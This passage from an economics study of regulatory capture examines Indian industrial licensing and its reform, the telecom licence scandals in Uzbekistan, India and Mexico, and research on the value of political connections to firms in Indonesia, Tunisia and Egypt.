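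The committee's evidence on unused licences is stronger than Hazari's because it covered all kinds of firms. Smaller companies left as many licences unused as the houses did, probably in most cases because they lacked money, materials or foreign currency. The charge of deliberately shutting out competitors therefore fits a handful of houses, mainly because they held several licences for the same product.

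### Bribery and lawful advantage

The 1991 Project's summary of the Dutt report, *Report of the Industrial Licensing Policy Enquiry Committee*, says the report was mainly about "rampant corruption" and that business houses colluded with officials to obtain multiple licences. The government told Parliament in August 1969 that the committee had pointed to specific cases in which lapses and improprieties had allegedly benefited large groups. But according to the newspaper article, the committee relied on documents, called no witnesses to speak to its results, and said it focused mainly on the defects of the system. Hazari also worked only from official files. Neither inquiry could measure bribery, which is seldom recorded in committee minutes.

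Much of what they found did not require bribery. The Birlas knew the procedures, could apply through several companies, and could afford to keep applying after a refusal. Hazari credited them with an "imaginative understanding of licensing formalities". *Entrepreneurship and Rent Seeking in India* (Rajan, 1988) mentions that large firms could also pay lobbyists in Delhi to cultivate licensing officials. A newcomer with one good project had no such staff. Prosecuting corrupt officials would have left these advantages in place.

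The case comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than Delhi's autorickshaw permits did. The government had stated the public interest, which included preventing monopoly. Some business houses gained when licensing departed from it, and Hazari found signs of intent. However, officials who refused a newcomer because licensed capacity was full were mostly applying the rules as written. That rule already favoured the houses, so they did not have to win over each official. Even the pro-business article conceded that large sections of business tacitly approved of controls, preferring "the crutches of controls to the efficiency of competition".

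### Reform by adding rules

Hazari proposed that the government cancel unused licences from before 1965, limit each business house to one licence per product, and exempt small projects. Officials would then have examined 29 percent of applications, which accounted for 71 percent of proposed investment. The government had already freed 40 industries from licensing in 1966, mostly ones that needed little foreign currency.

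The Dutt Committee wanted to keep licensing and use it against the large houses. Parliament passed the Monopolies and Restrictive Trade Practices Act in 1969, and a new industrial policy in 1970 confined the large houses to core, heavy and export industries. The *Economic & Political Weekly* agreed in an editorial that concentration was a problem but argued that the lending policies of financial institutions would deal with it better than licensing.

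Rajiv Gandhi, who became prime minister in 1984, freed about a third of industries from licensing in 1985. In 1991 India ran short of foreign currency and the International Monetary Fund pressed for reform. P. V. Narasimha Rao's government then abolished most industrial licensing, keeping it only for a few industries for reasons such as security, safety and the environment. Brookings' *The Road to the 1991 Industrial Policy Reforms and Beyond* (2018) credits the reforms to Rao, his finance minister Manmohan Singh, and the senior official Amar Nath Verma, who enforced them within the bureaucracy.

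### After the licences went

The two waves of reform freed some industries from licensing years before others, which allows a comparison. *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization* (Aghion, Burgess and colleagues, 2008) uses data from India's Annual Survey of Industries for 1980 to 1997. The data cover an average of 64 industries in each of 16 states, for a total of 18,324 observations.

The number of factories rose by about 6 percent in industries freed from licensing, relative to industries that still needed licences, as we would expect if licences had kept firms out. Output rose by about 3 percent, which is too small an increase to distinguish from chance. Output went up in nine states and down in seven. The survey does not record who owned each factory, so an additional factory might have belonged to a newcomer or to one of the old business houses.

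Aghion and colleagues suspected that labour law explained the differences between states. India's states may amend the national law on industrial disputes, so the researchers scored each amendment +1 if it favoured workers, −1 if it favoured employers, and 0 if neither, and added up the scores over time. By 1997 West Bengal stood at +4 and Andhra Pradesh at −3. They then estimated:

log output = state-industry effect + industry-year effect + state-year effect + θ × (delicensed × labour score) + error

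The first three terms remove lasting differences such as those between textiles in Gujarat and textiles in Bihar, nationwide changes in an industry, and statewide changes in a given year. The remaining variation shows whether freeing an industry from licensing helped it more in employer-friendly states than in worker-friendly ones.

The estimate of θ was −0.054, so each additional point in favour of workers was associated with about 5 percent less output in an industry after delicensing. At West Bengal's score of 4, the reduction is 0.216 on the log scale, or about 19 percent. Across all of West Bengal's registered factories, including those in industries that still needed licences, output in 1997 was an estimated 18 percent lower than it would have been if labour law had made no difference to the reform's effect. By the same comparison, output in Andhra Pradesh and Tamil Nadu was about 10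 percent higher.

The result held when the researchers used each state's labour score from 1980, before the reforms, and when they allowed for tariff cuts and the opening to foreign investment. They also assigned delicensing dates to industries at random 100 times, and in 93 of these trials the link with labour law was weaker than with the real dates. Industries that grew faster in the early 1980s were not delicensed any earlier or later than others, which makes it less likely that ministers chose industries that were already doing well. However, the labour score gives a minor amendment the same weight as a major one, and worker-friendly states may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

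The same study found that, within each industry, output grew much more after delicensing in the states where output per worker was in the top third, and much less where it was in the bottom third. This fits the idea that licences had protected weak producers, and that production moved to stronger ones after delicensing. But the researchers ranked the states again each year, and a jump in output also raises output per worker, so part of the pattern is automatic. The pattern also does not show that individual factories became more productive.

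### Licensing and slow growth

The evidence cannot show how much licensing contributed to India's slow growth before the 1980s, though critics often blame it. The India Forum's article, drawing on the economic historian Chirashree Dasgupta, notes that industry grew under licensing. Cement, paper and sugar expanded, and firms moved into diesel engines, bicycles and sewing machines. Firms also faced controls on prices, imports, credit and foreign partnerships, so they would still have been constrained without the licence requirement. Public-sector projects, which Hazari expected to make up about 60 percent of large-scale industrial investment in the next plan, were largely outside the licensing system. Hazari thought most of the system's defects came from poor planning.

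The study of delicensing cannot fill this gap. It covers only registered factories, which produced about 9 percent of state output. It also compares industries with one another, so it would miss any gain that reached both licensed and delicensed industries, such as cheaper parts or a general rise in business confidence.

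## Telecom licences in Uzbekistan, India and Mexico

India could abolish most of its industrial licences in 1991 because industries such as cement do not need a limit on the number of firms. Mobile phone companies are harder to free from licensing because networks that use the same radio frequencies in the same place interfere with each other. Somebody has to decide which company gets which frequencies, and a company without any cannot operate. Uzbekistan, India and Mexico all gave this power to a ministry or an agency, and in all three countries someone improperly influenced or blocked its decisions.

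### Uzbekistan: payments to the president's daughter

Between 2004 and 2012, VimpelCom of Amsterdam, Telia of Stockholm and MTS of Moscow paid more than $865 million in bribes to Gulnara Karimova, the daughter of Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov. The total comes from a March 2019 press release by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Former Uzbek Government Official And Uzbek Telecommunications Executive Charged In Bribery*. American prosecutors could charge the three phone companies because they had listed shares in the United States and moved the money through New York banks.

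The evidence is unusually good for a bribery case. In its 2016 settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice, VimpelCom accepted responsibility for the conduct described in the department's *Statement of Facts*. Telia admitted to the department that the charges against it were true. MTS settled its case in 2019, and one of its Uzbek subsidiaries pleaded guilty. Karimova has not stood trial in the United States, so the American charges against her remain unproven.

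The payments fall into three groups:

| Company | Share deals | Frequencies and phone numbers | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VimpelCom, 2007–2012 | $37.5m | $55m | $22m | $114.5m |
| Telia, 2007–2010 | $220m | $109.2m | $2m | $331.2m |
| MTS, 2004–2012 | $350m | $30m | $40.8m | $420.8m |

In the share deals, the companies bought stakes in their own Uzbek businesses from Karimova at inflated prices. MTS entered the country in 2004 by buying the operator Uzdunrobita. It paid an American shareholder $21 million for 41 percent and Karimova's shell company $100 million for 33 percent, about six times as much per share. She kept another 26 percent, which MTS could buy within three years for $37.7 million plus interest. In 2006 she demanded a change to that contract, and in 2007 MTS paid her $250 million for the same shares, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States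 of America v. Mobile TeleSystems PJSC* (2019).

Selling frequencies took more ingenuity, because Uzbek law did not let a company transfer them. Karimova had influence over the telecom regulator, UzACI, and her associates used it to get round the ban. VimpelCom's purchase of 3G frequencies in 2007 went as follows:

1. On 27 September a subsidiary of Karimova's shell company obtained a licence to use the frequencies.
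2. The subsidiary agreed to give them up, and on 7 November VimpelCom paid the shell company $10 million.
3. By the next day the regulator had assigned the frequencies to Unitel, VimpelCom's Uzbek operator.
4. On 9 November VimpelCom paid the remaining $15 million.

Telia bought 3G frequencies in the same way that December, although lawyers had advised that the contract would be invalid. In 2011 VimpelCom paid $30 million for "consulting" on 4G frequencies that Unitel could not use, and received reports copied almost entirely from Wikipedia, other websites and VimpelCom's own files. A senior consultant at the company asked why it was paying only the agent and nothing to the Uzbek government. The Uzbek public lost money that its treasury could have collected by selling the frequencies itself.

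### Bribery or extortion?

The companies had reasons to seek Karimova out. In early 2007 Telia wanted to buy an operator called Coscom, whose owners had been talking to Russian and Qatari buyers that Uzbek authorities opposed. On 7 February the regulator forced Coscom to shut down its network for ten days. Within two weeks Telia managers were emailing each other about reaching people close to the president's family, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Telia Company AB* (2017). Telia bought Coscom, and prosecutors put its gain from the Uzbek business at about $457 million.

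VimpelCom similarly paid $60 million for Burtel, which had 2,500 subscribers and in which Karimova held an interest. VimpelCom's managers called Burtel an "entry ticket" that would make the company the preferred buyer of Unitel, which had 300,000 subscribers and cost $200 million. They also told directors that buying Unitel alone would make a powerful enemy who might have its licences revoked.

After the companies had invested, threats played a larger part in extracting payments. In 2008 MTS declined a deal that would have benefited Karimova. In April the regulator complained about Uzdunrobita's connection quality and threatened to suspend its licence. One MTS executive told colleagues that this was Karimova's revenge. By July she was demanding $50 million. An internal memo warned that refusing could lead to a suspension or a forced sale, and that no legal option offered reliable protection.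 MTS paid $30 million for frequencies and most of the rest by overpaying for an advertising company, at a price MTS's own planning department called "a pure fairy tale".

MTS still hoped its money would bring the wider licences, tax benefits and easier currency conversion listed in the memo. One executive had proposed an "annual subscription fee for 'happiness'". But when MTS stopped meeting Karimova's demands in 2012, her associate threatened to have its local executives arrested. On 13 August a court withdrew all of Uzdunrobita's licences, and two weeks later it rejected the appeal. MTS wrote off $579 million and set aside another $500 million for Uzbek tax and antitrust claims.

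VimpelCom's managers could see what had happened to MTS. In January 2013 one of them valued the risks of refusing further bribes, including the loss of the licence, at $61.2 million. Paying would have cost $16 million, mostly for protection from the state.

Extortion therefore describes the later years better than capture does. When the companies entered the market, they were seeking a rent and could have walked away at little cost. Once they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on their networks, Karimova could threaten to take those networks away. The companies never controlled the regulator or wrote its rules. If anyone had captured the state, it was the ruling family.

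The case also tests Shleifer and Vishny's idea that a single corrupt official does less damage than several. Karimova took bribes from all three operators and at various times held shares in all of them, so she had reason to let them grow, and they did. But she also destroyed the one that stopped paying, so her self-interest gave the companies only limited protection.

### How the payments came to light

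Several people inside the companies objected. In February 2007 a new executive at MTS emailed colleagues press articles about Karimova and warned of prosecution. His colleagues restricted who could see the warnings, then hired an American law firm without telling it that they knew who owned the shell company. VimpelCom's managers obtained favourable legal opinions by withholding the same information. The usual safeguards of board approval and outside legal advice made the payments look legitimate.

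The dealings were exposed from outside Uzbekistan, when Swedish public television broadcast a documentary on Telia in September 2012. Swedish prosecutors opened an investigation soon afterwards. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, investigated the payments in 2015, according to its article *Telia to Pay US$ 965 Million to Resolve Karimova Bribery Case* (2017). The three companies eventually paid more than $2.6 billion in fines and surrendered profits in several countries.

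Individuals have mostly fared better than the companies. BTW Media notes that Swedish courts acquitted the Telia executives tried there. In July 2026 a Swiss federal court dropped its case against Karimova because she is in prison in Uzbekistan until December 2028 and the time limit for trying her would expire before then. According to La Télé's *affaire karimova : Lombard Odier condamné à 3 millions d'amende* (2026), the court confiscated more than 400 million Swiss francs, convicted a former banker of money laundering and fined his bank, Lombard Odier. The judgment is not final.

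### India: first come, first served

In January 2008 India's Department of Telecommunications issued 122 new mobile network licences at prices set in June 2001. Between those dates the number of mobile subscribers had grown from a few million to more than 200 million. A nationwide licence cost about 16.6 billion rupees, or roughly $415 million. At that price many more firms wanted licences than the available frequencies could support.

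The department's rule was first come, first served, and officials changed it twice. In September 2007 they announced that they would take applications until 1 October. On 10 January 2008 they announced that they would consider only those received by 25 September, which cut the field from 575 applications to 232. They also gave priority to the applicants who first met the conditions for a licence, including payment of the fee, rather than to those who had applied first. Applicants had a few hours that afternoon to collect their letters, and some already had bank drafts ready.

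India's Comptroller and Auditor General reported in November 2010 that 85 of the 122 licences had gone to ineligible companies. The two main grounds were that a company had misrepresented its core business or had too little share capital (Sukhtankar 2015, *The Impact of Corruption on Consumer Markets*). The winners included property companies, vegetable wholesalers and shell companies.

### What the licences were worth

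The auditor's report became famous for its estimate that the government had lost 1.77 trillion rupees ($44.2 billion), which Sukhtankar compares to India's entire defence budget. The auditor applied the prices companies paid for 3G frequencies at a 2010 auction to the 2G frequencies, then subtracted what the government had received.

That method probably overstates the loss, because the 3G frequencies could carry faster data services and the auction took place two years later. Only about 1.02 trillion rupees of the total concerned the 122 new licences. The rest came from letting existing operators add a second technology and from giving some of them more frequencies than their contracts provided for. A second estimate, based on the premiums investors paid for stakes in the new licence holders, is $14.4 billion. This seems a better guide, since it reflects what buyers offered for these particular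 licences at the time.

India's Supreme Court cancelled all 122 licences from the 2008 award on 2 February 2012, holding that the process had been arbitrary and unconstitutional. The government auctioned frequencies again that November and raised about 94 billion rupees, roughly a third of what it had hoped for. This result is weak evidence of what an auction would have raised in 2008, because the reserve price was high, and by November 2012 the market was crowded and the companies were short of cash. Defenders of the 2008 award nonetheless took it as proof that the loss had been imaginary.

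### The trial

Police arrested Andimuthu Raja, the minister who had overseen the award, in 2011. Prosecutors also charged companies including Reliance Telecom, Unitech Wireless and Swan Telecom, according to GlobalCapital's *INDIA*. Sukhtankar, writing during the trial, reported that investigators had found bribes of up to $1 billion. The main bribe prosecutors tried to prove in court was far smaller, a payment of 2 billion rupees to a television channel linked to Raja's party.

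On 21 December 2017 the trial judge acquitted Raja and all the other defendants. He wrote that he had waited seven years for legally admissible evidence and that nobody had brought him any. The Central Bureau of Investigation, which had led the inquiry, appealed, and in March 2024 the Delhi High Court agreed to hear the appeal.

The cancellation and the acquittals are compatible because the Supreme Court asked whether the process was fair, which did not depend on a bribe, while the trial judge needed proof that particular people had committed a crime. On Carpenter and Moss's standard, the 2008 award departed from the public interest and benefited firms, but nobody has proved in court that the firms' own actions caused that departure.

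### Did phone users suffer?

Kapil Sibal, a later telecom minister, argued that selling licences cheaply had benefited the public by lowering call prices. Sukhtankar tested whether the irregular awards had harmed phone users. India issues mobile licences by region, and some regions had more irregular awards, apparently because the armed forces already used more of the frequencies in some places. This matters for the test because the number of irregular licences then depended on military needs, not on how promising the local phone market was.

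He compared how prices, subscriber numbers, minutes of use, revenues and quality measures such as dropped calls changed after January 2008 in regions with many irregular licences and in regions with few. If calls became cheaper by the same amount in both, for example, the irregular licences had made no difference to prices. He ran the comparison with two definitions of an irregular licence, one based on the auditor's findings and one on evidence of wrongdoing from the criminal investigation.

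Regions with more irregular licences did no worse. Quality improved slightly more in those regions. The other differences were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the estimates ruled out large harm. The results held after allowing each region its own trend over time.

Sukhtankar's explanation is that the original winners soon passed the licences on. Indian law prohibited selling a licence directly, but a foreign operator could buy into the company that held one. Telenor of Norway and Etisalat of the United Arab Emirates entered India this way, paying far more than the licences had cost. Of the new licences, 68 percent ended up with someone other than the original winner. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that if rights can be traded easily, they will end up with whoever can make the best use of them, regardless of who held them first.

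Resale alone would not have protected customers, because a buyer with a monopoly could have raised prices to recover the premium. But the average number of operators in a region rose from 6.6 to 12.2, so a company that charged more would have lost customers. Sukhtankar contrasts this with Indian coal mining, where firms also obtained licences corruptly and may have done damage with their market power.

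The study compares Indian regions with one another, so it would miss harm that affected the whole country, such as honest investors staying away. It also does not compare the award with an auction, which might have brought in the same operators and raised billions of dollars for the treasury. The original winners collected the rent when they sold, as the first holders of taxi permits do. The buyers may not have priced in the risk of losing their licences, which the Supreme Court cancelled in 2012 along with everyone else's.

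### Mexico: a regulator that could not enforce its decisions

Mexico's dominant operator did not need a secret deal. In 1990 the government sold control of Telmex, the state telephone monopoly, to a group led by the businessman Carlos Slim. By 2012 his company América Móvil, which owned Telmex and the mobile operator Telcel, had about 80 percent of the country's fixed lines and 70 percent of its mobile subscribers.

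The most important disputes concerned the fee one network pays another to complete a call. Suppose Telcel has 70 percent of mobile customers and a small rival has 5 percent, and people call one another at random. The rival pays Telcel a fee on about 70 percent of its calls, while Telcel pays the rival on only about 5 percent. A high fee therefore raises the rival's average cost per call much more than Telcel's, even if both charge the same amount.

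The regulator, Cofetel, could order a lower fee, but a company could challenge the order through an *amparo*, a lawsuit asking a federal judge to protect a person or firm from an official act that may breach the constitution. The judge could suspend the order until the case ended, often years later. The dominant firm could therefore profit from the delay even when it expected to lose. Rival operators used the same tactic against decisions they disliked. In May 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could no longer suspend orders on these fees, but they could still suspend other decisions.

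Cofetel was also weak by design. The communications ministry kept the power to grant licences and impose penalties, so a company that failed to persuade the regulator could try again at the ministry.

In January 2012 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes Mexico, published a review of Mexican telecom policy. It estimated that poor competition had cost Mexico $129.2 billion between 2005 and 2009, or 1.8 percent of national income a year. The estimate combined what customers overpaid for the services they bought with the value of the additional services they would have bought at lower prices. The economists Jerry Hausman and Agustin Ros disputed it in 2013, arguing that the OECD should have compared Mexico with countries of similar income. The figure depends heavily on which countries Mexico is compared with. It can't be attributed to injunctions alone, because Telmex's head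 start and the ministry's own decisions also contributed to high prices.

### The regulator of 2013 and its abolition

A constitutional reform in June 2013 replaced Cofetel with the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT). The institute did not answer to the ministry, and it could issue licences and fines itself. Candidates for its board had to pass an exam before the president could nominate them and the Senate confirm them. Companies could still challenge its decisions in specialised courts, but judges could no longer suspend most decisions while a case was pending.

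In March 2014 the IFT declared América Móvil dominant and ordered it to share its infrastructure with rivals. A law passed that year barred the company from charging for calls that ended on its network. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in 2017, ruling that the IFT, not Congress, had the power to set the fee. The ruling helped América Móvil, but it also protected the regulator's independence.

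Mobile prices fell by around 40 percent in the five years after the reform, while overall prices rose. The American company AT&T entered the market in 2015 by buying two smaller operators. América Móvil's share of mobile subscribers declined only from about 70 percent to a little over 60, but its share of fixed broadband fell much further. Phone services were getting cheaper in most countries at the time, so the reform does not explain the whole drop in prices. Still, the timing and the arrival of a large new competitor suggest it had a real effect.

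The IFT lasted twelve years. In December 2024 Mexico changed its constitution to abolish several autonomous agencies, which the government said were expensive and served private interests. A telecom law of July 2025 created the Telecommunications Regulatory Commission within a new government agency for digital policy, and the commission replaced the IFT that October. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The commission may regulate well, but it is much less independent of the president than the IFT was.

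### Who acted, which rule, and who found out

In Mexico the firm plainly took the initiative, and did so in open court. In Uzbekistan the companies sought entry to the market, but Karimova set the terms and later enforced them. In India it is unclear who took the initiative, because investigators established what officials did but did not prove why.

The legal weaknesses also differed. Uzbekistan's regulator could hand out frequencies without a contest, and the ban on transferring them only created work for intermediaries. India had a first-come, first-served rule, but it did not fix the deadline or define who counted as first. An auction with published terms would have left Indian officials much less to decide, but it would have done little in Uzbekistan, where the winner would still have needed Karimova's goodwill to keep its licence. In Mexico, the weakness was a legal protection meant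 for citizens, which a rich company could use more often and for longer than anyone else.

Discovery depended on institutions that the beneficiaries did not control. India's auditor and courts exposed the 2008 award while the coalition responsible was still in power. Uzbekistan had no equivalent, so it was Swedish television and American prosecutors who exposed the payments there. The prosecutors had jurisdiction only because of share listings and dollar transfers, and a local firm paying bribes in local currency would probably have escaped notice. In Mexico the problem was already public, and the OECD estimated its cost.

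Ending the suspensions let Mexico's independent regulator act against a dominant company. But the same change would give a regulator under political control more power to extort, because it could ruin a firm before a court heard the firm's case. MTS, which had no independent judge to grant it an injunction, lost its Uzbek licences and then its appeal within a fortnight.

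## Company records: what connected firms gained

American prosecutors could trace the payments to Gulnara Karimova through company emails and New York banks. Most favours leave no such trail, so economists have looked for their effects in share prices, tax returns and lists of licence holders. These records cover thousands of firms, including many that no court has investigated.

Researchers first have to decide which firms are connected, then separate the value of the connection from the firms' other differences. Connected firms tend to be large, and their owners may simply be good at business. Comparing profits can also hide an advantage, because a firm that spends the gains from its connection on keeping the ruler happy may look no more profitable than its rivals.

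### Rumours about Suharto's health

An event study compares a firm's share price just before and just after a piece of news. The firm's managers, factories and customers stay the same over those few days, so a sudden fall shows how much investors think the news will cost the firm. If the news concerns only the ruler, and shares in firms close to him fall further than others, the extra fall measures how much investors think the connection is worth. The political scientist Brian Roberts used this method to study the death of a US senator and found small effects.

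Fisman (2001), in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, applied it to Indonesia, where President Suharto held so much power that closeness to one man was a reasonable measure of connection. The study worked as follows:

1. The Castle Group, a consulting firm in Jakarta, had rated the 25 largest business groups by how much their profits depended on political ties. Fisman converted its ratings to a scale from 0 to 4, on which the companies of Suharto's children scored 4. This covered 79 firms on the stock exchange.
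2. He searched news reports from 1995 to 1997 for rumours about Suharto's health and found six episodes, each lasting a few days at most.
3. For each episode he estimated return = α + ρ × dependency + error. Here ρ is the change in a firm's return, in percentage points, for each extra point on the scale.
4. He measured how seriously investors took each rumour by the fall in the Jakarta index, after removing movements it shared with other Asian markets.

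Dependent firms did worse in all six episodes. In July 1996, when Suharto left for a medical check-up in Germany, ρ was −0.95, so the most dependent firms lost about 3.8 percentage points more than the least dependent. The gap was wider when the market took the rumour more seriously. Pooling the episodes gave:

ρ = −0.19 + 0.28 × (net market return, in percent)

If a rumour took 1 percent off the market, each point on the scale cost a firm another 0.47 percentage points.

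These rumours only raised the chance that Suharto would go. To estimate the full value of a connection, Fisman asked investment bankers in Jakarta how far the market would drop if Suharto died suddenly. Their most common answer was 20 percent. With that figure, the formula gives a ρ of about −5.8, so a firm rated 4 would lose about 23 percentage points more than a firm rated 0. This estimate depends on the bankers' guess, and Fisman warns that it goes far beyond the range of his data.

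Fisman tested whether connected firms simply react more strongly to any bad news. They did no worse than other firms in the days after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997, or on days after the American stock market had fallen by more than 2 percent.

When Suharto resigned in May 1998, share returns bore no systematic relation to firms' dependency on him. Fisman points out that the currency had collapsed, there were riots, few shares were trading, and Suharto's successor was an ally. These are good reasons not to treat the resignation as a clean test of the method, but the 23-point estimate remains unconfirmed.

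Olken stresses in *Corruption Lecture 4*, a set of teaching slides, that the method measures perceptions. According to Diwan, Keefer and Schiffbauer (2015) in *Pyramid Capitalism*, a connected firm could also lose value for several reasons: a new leader would end its favours, it would lose its protection from predatory officials, or the new regime might take revenge. Only the loss of favours would point to capture. Telling these reasons apart requires records of the favours themselves.

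### Who received the import licences

Mobarak and Purbasari (2005), in *Political Trade Protection in Developing Countries*, used the rumours to identify connected Indonesian firms. They tested whether each of 285 listed firms lost value on the 15 days when a newspaper reported bad news about Suharto's health. The drop was statistically significant for 29 firms. With so many tests, about seven firms would be expected to show such a drop by chance, so a few of the 29 may have had no real connection. The researchers then identified these firms' directors, the business groups those directors ran, and the groups' other companies, which gave them 237 connected firms among 22,386 manufacturers.

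In 1997 Indonesia allowed only licence holders to import 197 products, and officials chose who got a licence. Twenty firms made powdered, condensed and preserved milk, for example, but only eight were approved importers. One of the eight belonged to the business group of Suharto's son Bambang and could import 12 ingredients. Some of its competitors could import three or four, and others none.

Connected firms were 6 to 22 percentage points more likely than others to hold a licence, depending on the sample and statistical method. Only 1.5 percent of all the manufacturers held one. More productive firms were no more likely to get a licence. Industries with connected firms did not have higher tariffs, which fits the theory that connected firms prefer licences to tariffs.

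The finding could be circular if investors sold a firm's shares because they expected it to lose its licence under a new president. Mobarak and Purbasari therefore repeated the test, counting only firms owned by Suharto's blood relatives as connected, because family ties don't depend on holding a licence. These firms were 4.8 percentage points more likely to have one. The list of licence holders dates from 2000, two years after Suharto fell, so it may omit licences that his successors had withdrawn.

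The licences appear to have changed the industries as well. Between 1990 and 1997 the four largest firms' share of the market rose by 11 percentage points in industries with licensed firms and by 3 percentage points in other industries. The link between a firm's productivity and its market share weakened in licensed industries and grew slightly stronger elsewhere. Licensed firms grew faster than others, but their rate of return did not improve.

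### The Ben Ali family's firms

In Tunisia, researchers could identify connected firms from confiscation records. After President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled in 2011, the new government confiscated the assets of 114 people, including Ben Ali, his relatives and his in-laws. Rijkers, Freund and Nucifora (2014), in *All in the Family*, obtained a list of 252 confiscated firms and found 220 of them in the national register of private firms outside farming. They took output and profits from tax records.

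In 2010 the family's firms had 0.8 percent of private-sector wage jobs, 3.2 percent of output and 21.3 percent of net profits. The profit share is famous but needs some care, because net profit is profits minus losses. The other firms reported $5.3 billion in profits and $4.2 billion in losses, a net of only $1.1 billion, so the family's $233 million looks large by comparison. (The study's own dollar totals give a share nearer 18 percent.) Excluding loss-making firms, the family's share was 6.8 percent, still more than eight times its share of jobs.

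Tunisia's 1993 investment code restricted entry in two ways. Firms needed government authorisation to enter some sectors, such as telecommunications, air transport and real estate. Foreigners needed permission from a commission chaired by the prime minister to own more than half of a company in an overlapping list of sectors. The commission handled two or three applications a year and approved about half of them.

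The family's firms were more likely than others to be in sectors with these restrictions. Among firms covered by the code, 64 percent of the family's were in sectors that limited foreign ownership, compared with 36 percent of others. The shares in sectors that required authorisation were 64 and 45 percent.

Rijkers and colleagues then compared firms of similar size and age in the same broad industry. A typical family firm's market share was 6.3 percentage points higher than its competitors'. All of this advantage came from restricted sectors. Authorisation requirements added 4 points to a family firm's market share, and limits on foreign investors added 6.4. The average unconnected firm in sectors that required authorisation had a share of only 0.27 percent.

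Where neither restriction applied, the family's firms were less profitable than their rivals, which counts against the idea that the president's relatives were simply better at business. They could still have been unusually good at dealing with officials, but in a country where the president's word decides such matters, that skill may not differ much from being related to him.

### Were the rules written for the family?

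The family could have gained from restrictions without having designed any of them. But Ben Ali personally signed the decrees that amended the code, so researchers know who made the changes. Rijkers and colleagues examined 22 decrees from 1994 to 2010 and counted how often a sector received a new restriction in a given year:

| Family firm already in the sector? | Sector-years | New authorisation rules | New limits on foreign investors |
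|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 451 | 7 (1.6%) | 9 (2.0%) |
| No | 5,058 | 38 (0.8%) | 19 (0.4%) |

New limits on foreign investors were about five times as likely where the family already had a firm, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. New authorisation rules were twice as likely there, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

New restrictions also coincided with the founding of family firms. In 2007 a decree required cement producers to obtain authorisation, and in 2008 the president's brother-in-law Belhassen Trabelsi founded Carthage Cement. Across all sectors, 45 new authorisation rules were introduced, and a family firm started up in the same year or the next in four of those cases. The same happened in three of the 28 cases of new limits on foreign investment. Chance alone would have produced one or two of each, so the statistical evidence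 depends on very few cases.

In the same table, most new restrictions fell on sectors where the family had no firm. The family more often moved into sectors that were already restricted. Of the 129 family firms that entered sectors covered by the code, 57 percent went into those with limits on foreign investors, although only 18 percent of sectors had such limits.

Profitability may explain part of the pattern. A government might restrict telecommunications for its own reasons, and Ben Ali's relatives might choose the industry because it makes money. In the journal version, *All in the family*, Rijkers, Freund and Nucifora (2017) accept that some of the results arise because the relatives chose the most profitable sectors, and that cause is hard to establish. They consider the evidence consistent with abuse of the rules. This reading is fairer than the one in the World Bank's question-and-answer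 page, *All in the Family, State Capture in Tunisia* (2014), which treats the decrees as proof that Ben Ali changed the law whenever a lucrative sector lacked protection.

The evidence is therefore strong that entry rules enriched the family, moderate that the president added some rules for its benefit, and weak that he designed the system for that purpose. The family would have gained whatever his intent, because his government decided who could enter.

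### Egypt: favours beyond entry

Under President Hosni Mubarak, connected Egyptian firms gained from a wider range of favours. In 2015 Diwan and colleagues asked bankers, lawyers and anti-corruption groups to name politically connected businessmen. They kept 32 who had held senior posts in the government or ruling party, had close relatives who had done so, or were old friends of the Mubarak family. They found 469 firms that these men ran, owned or had invested in. The revised study, *Pyramid Capitalism* (Diwan, Keefer and Schiffbauer, 2016), counts 385, apparently because it leaves out firms linked only through private equity funds.

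This approach can wrongly include businessmen who never used their position. A confiscation list like Tunisia's can instead miss cronies who made peace with the new rulers. About half of the Egyptian names also appeared on lists of confiscated assets.

The 2015 study reports four kinds of advantage:

- **Import barriers.** As Egypt cut its tariffs, it added technical barriers such as import licences and quality inspections. Among connected manufacturing and mining firms, 71 percent were in industries with at least three such barriers, compared with 4 percent of all firms. Counting industries instead of firms gives a smaller gap: 59 percent of industries with a connected firm had three or more barriers, and 38 percent of the others did.
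- **Energy subsidies.** Subsidies to energy-intensive industries cost $7.4 billion in 2010, or 2.9 percent of national income. These industries contained 45 percent of connected firms and 8 percent of all firms. A firm needed a government licence to open a new steel or cement plant, which kept out others who might have claimed the cheap energy.
- **Land.** Manufacturers were more likely to have obtained land from the government if they were in an industry with many connected firms.
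- **Enforcement.** In industries with a connected firm, manufacturers waited on average 86 fewer days for a construction permit. The waits also varied more, as they would if officials rushed some firms through and left their rivals in the queue.

The evidence on land and permits comes from anonymous World Bank surveys, so researchers could not tell which respondents were connected. The energy figures measure how much energy an industry uses, not what each firm received. Large firms would also probably dominate steel and cement under any government.

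In data on about 250 larger firms, connected firms were more profitable only in industries with import barriers or heavy energy use. Diwan and colleagues conclude that import barriers and energy subsidies account for the extra profits. However, the profit gap disappeared soon after Mubarak fell in February 2011, while most of the barriers and subsidies stayed, so the profits depended on more than the published rules. The researchers suggest that connected firms lost other favours, such as lenient enforcement, or that the new government made business harder for them.

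### What happened to the other firms

Suppose an ordinary steel firm spends 100 to make a tonne, while a connected rival spends 80 because it gets cheap energy and land. A new furnace would cut the ordinary firm's cost to 90. That would win customers from rivals with costs of 100 but few from the connected firm, so the ordinary firm does not buy the furnace. The connected firm has little reason to invest either, since nobody is close to catching up. Diwan and colleagues take this argument from a theory by the economist Philippe Aghion and others, which predicts that a sector with one heavily favoured firm will grow slowly and fill up with small, unproductive businesses.

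In Egypt, connected businessmen expanded into new parts of the economy from the late 1990s, as Mubarak's son Gamal gained influence. The 2016 study identifies 164 sectors that had no connected firm in 1996. Connected firms had entered 26 of them by 2005. Between the business censuses of 1996 and 2006, employment grew more slowly in those 26 sectors than in the other 138, even though the connected firms' own jobs counted towards the total. The 26 sectors also ended up with a larger share of small firms.

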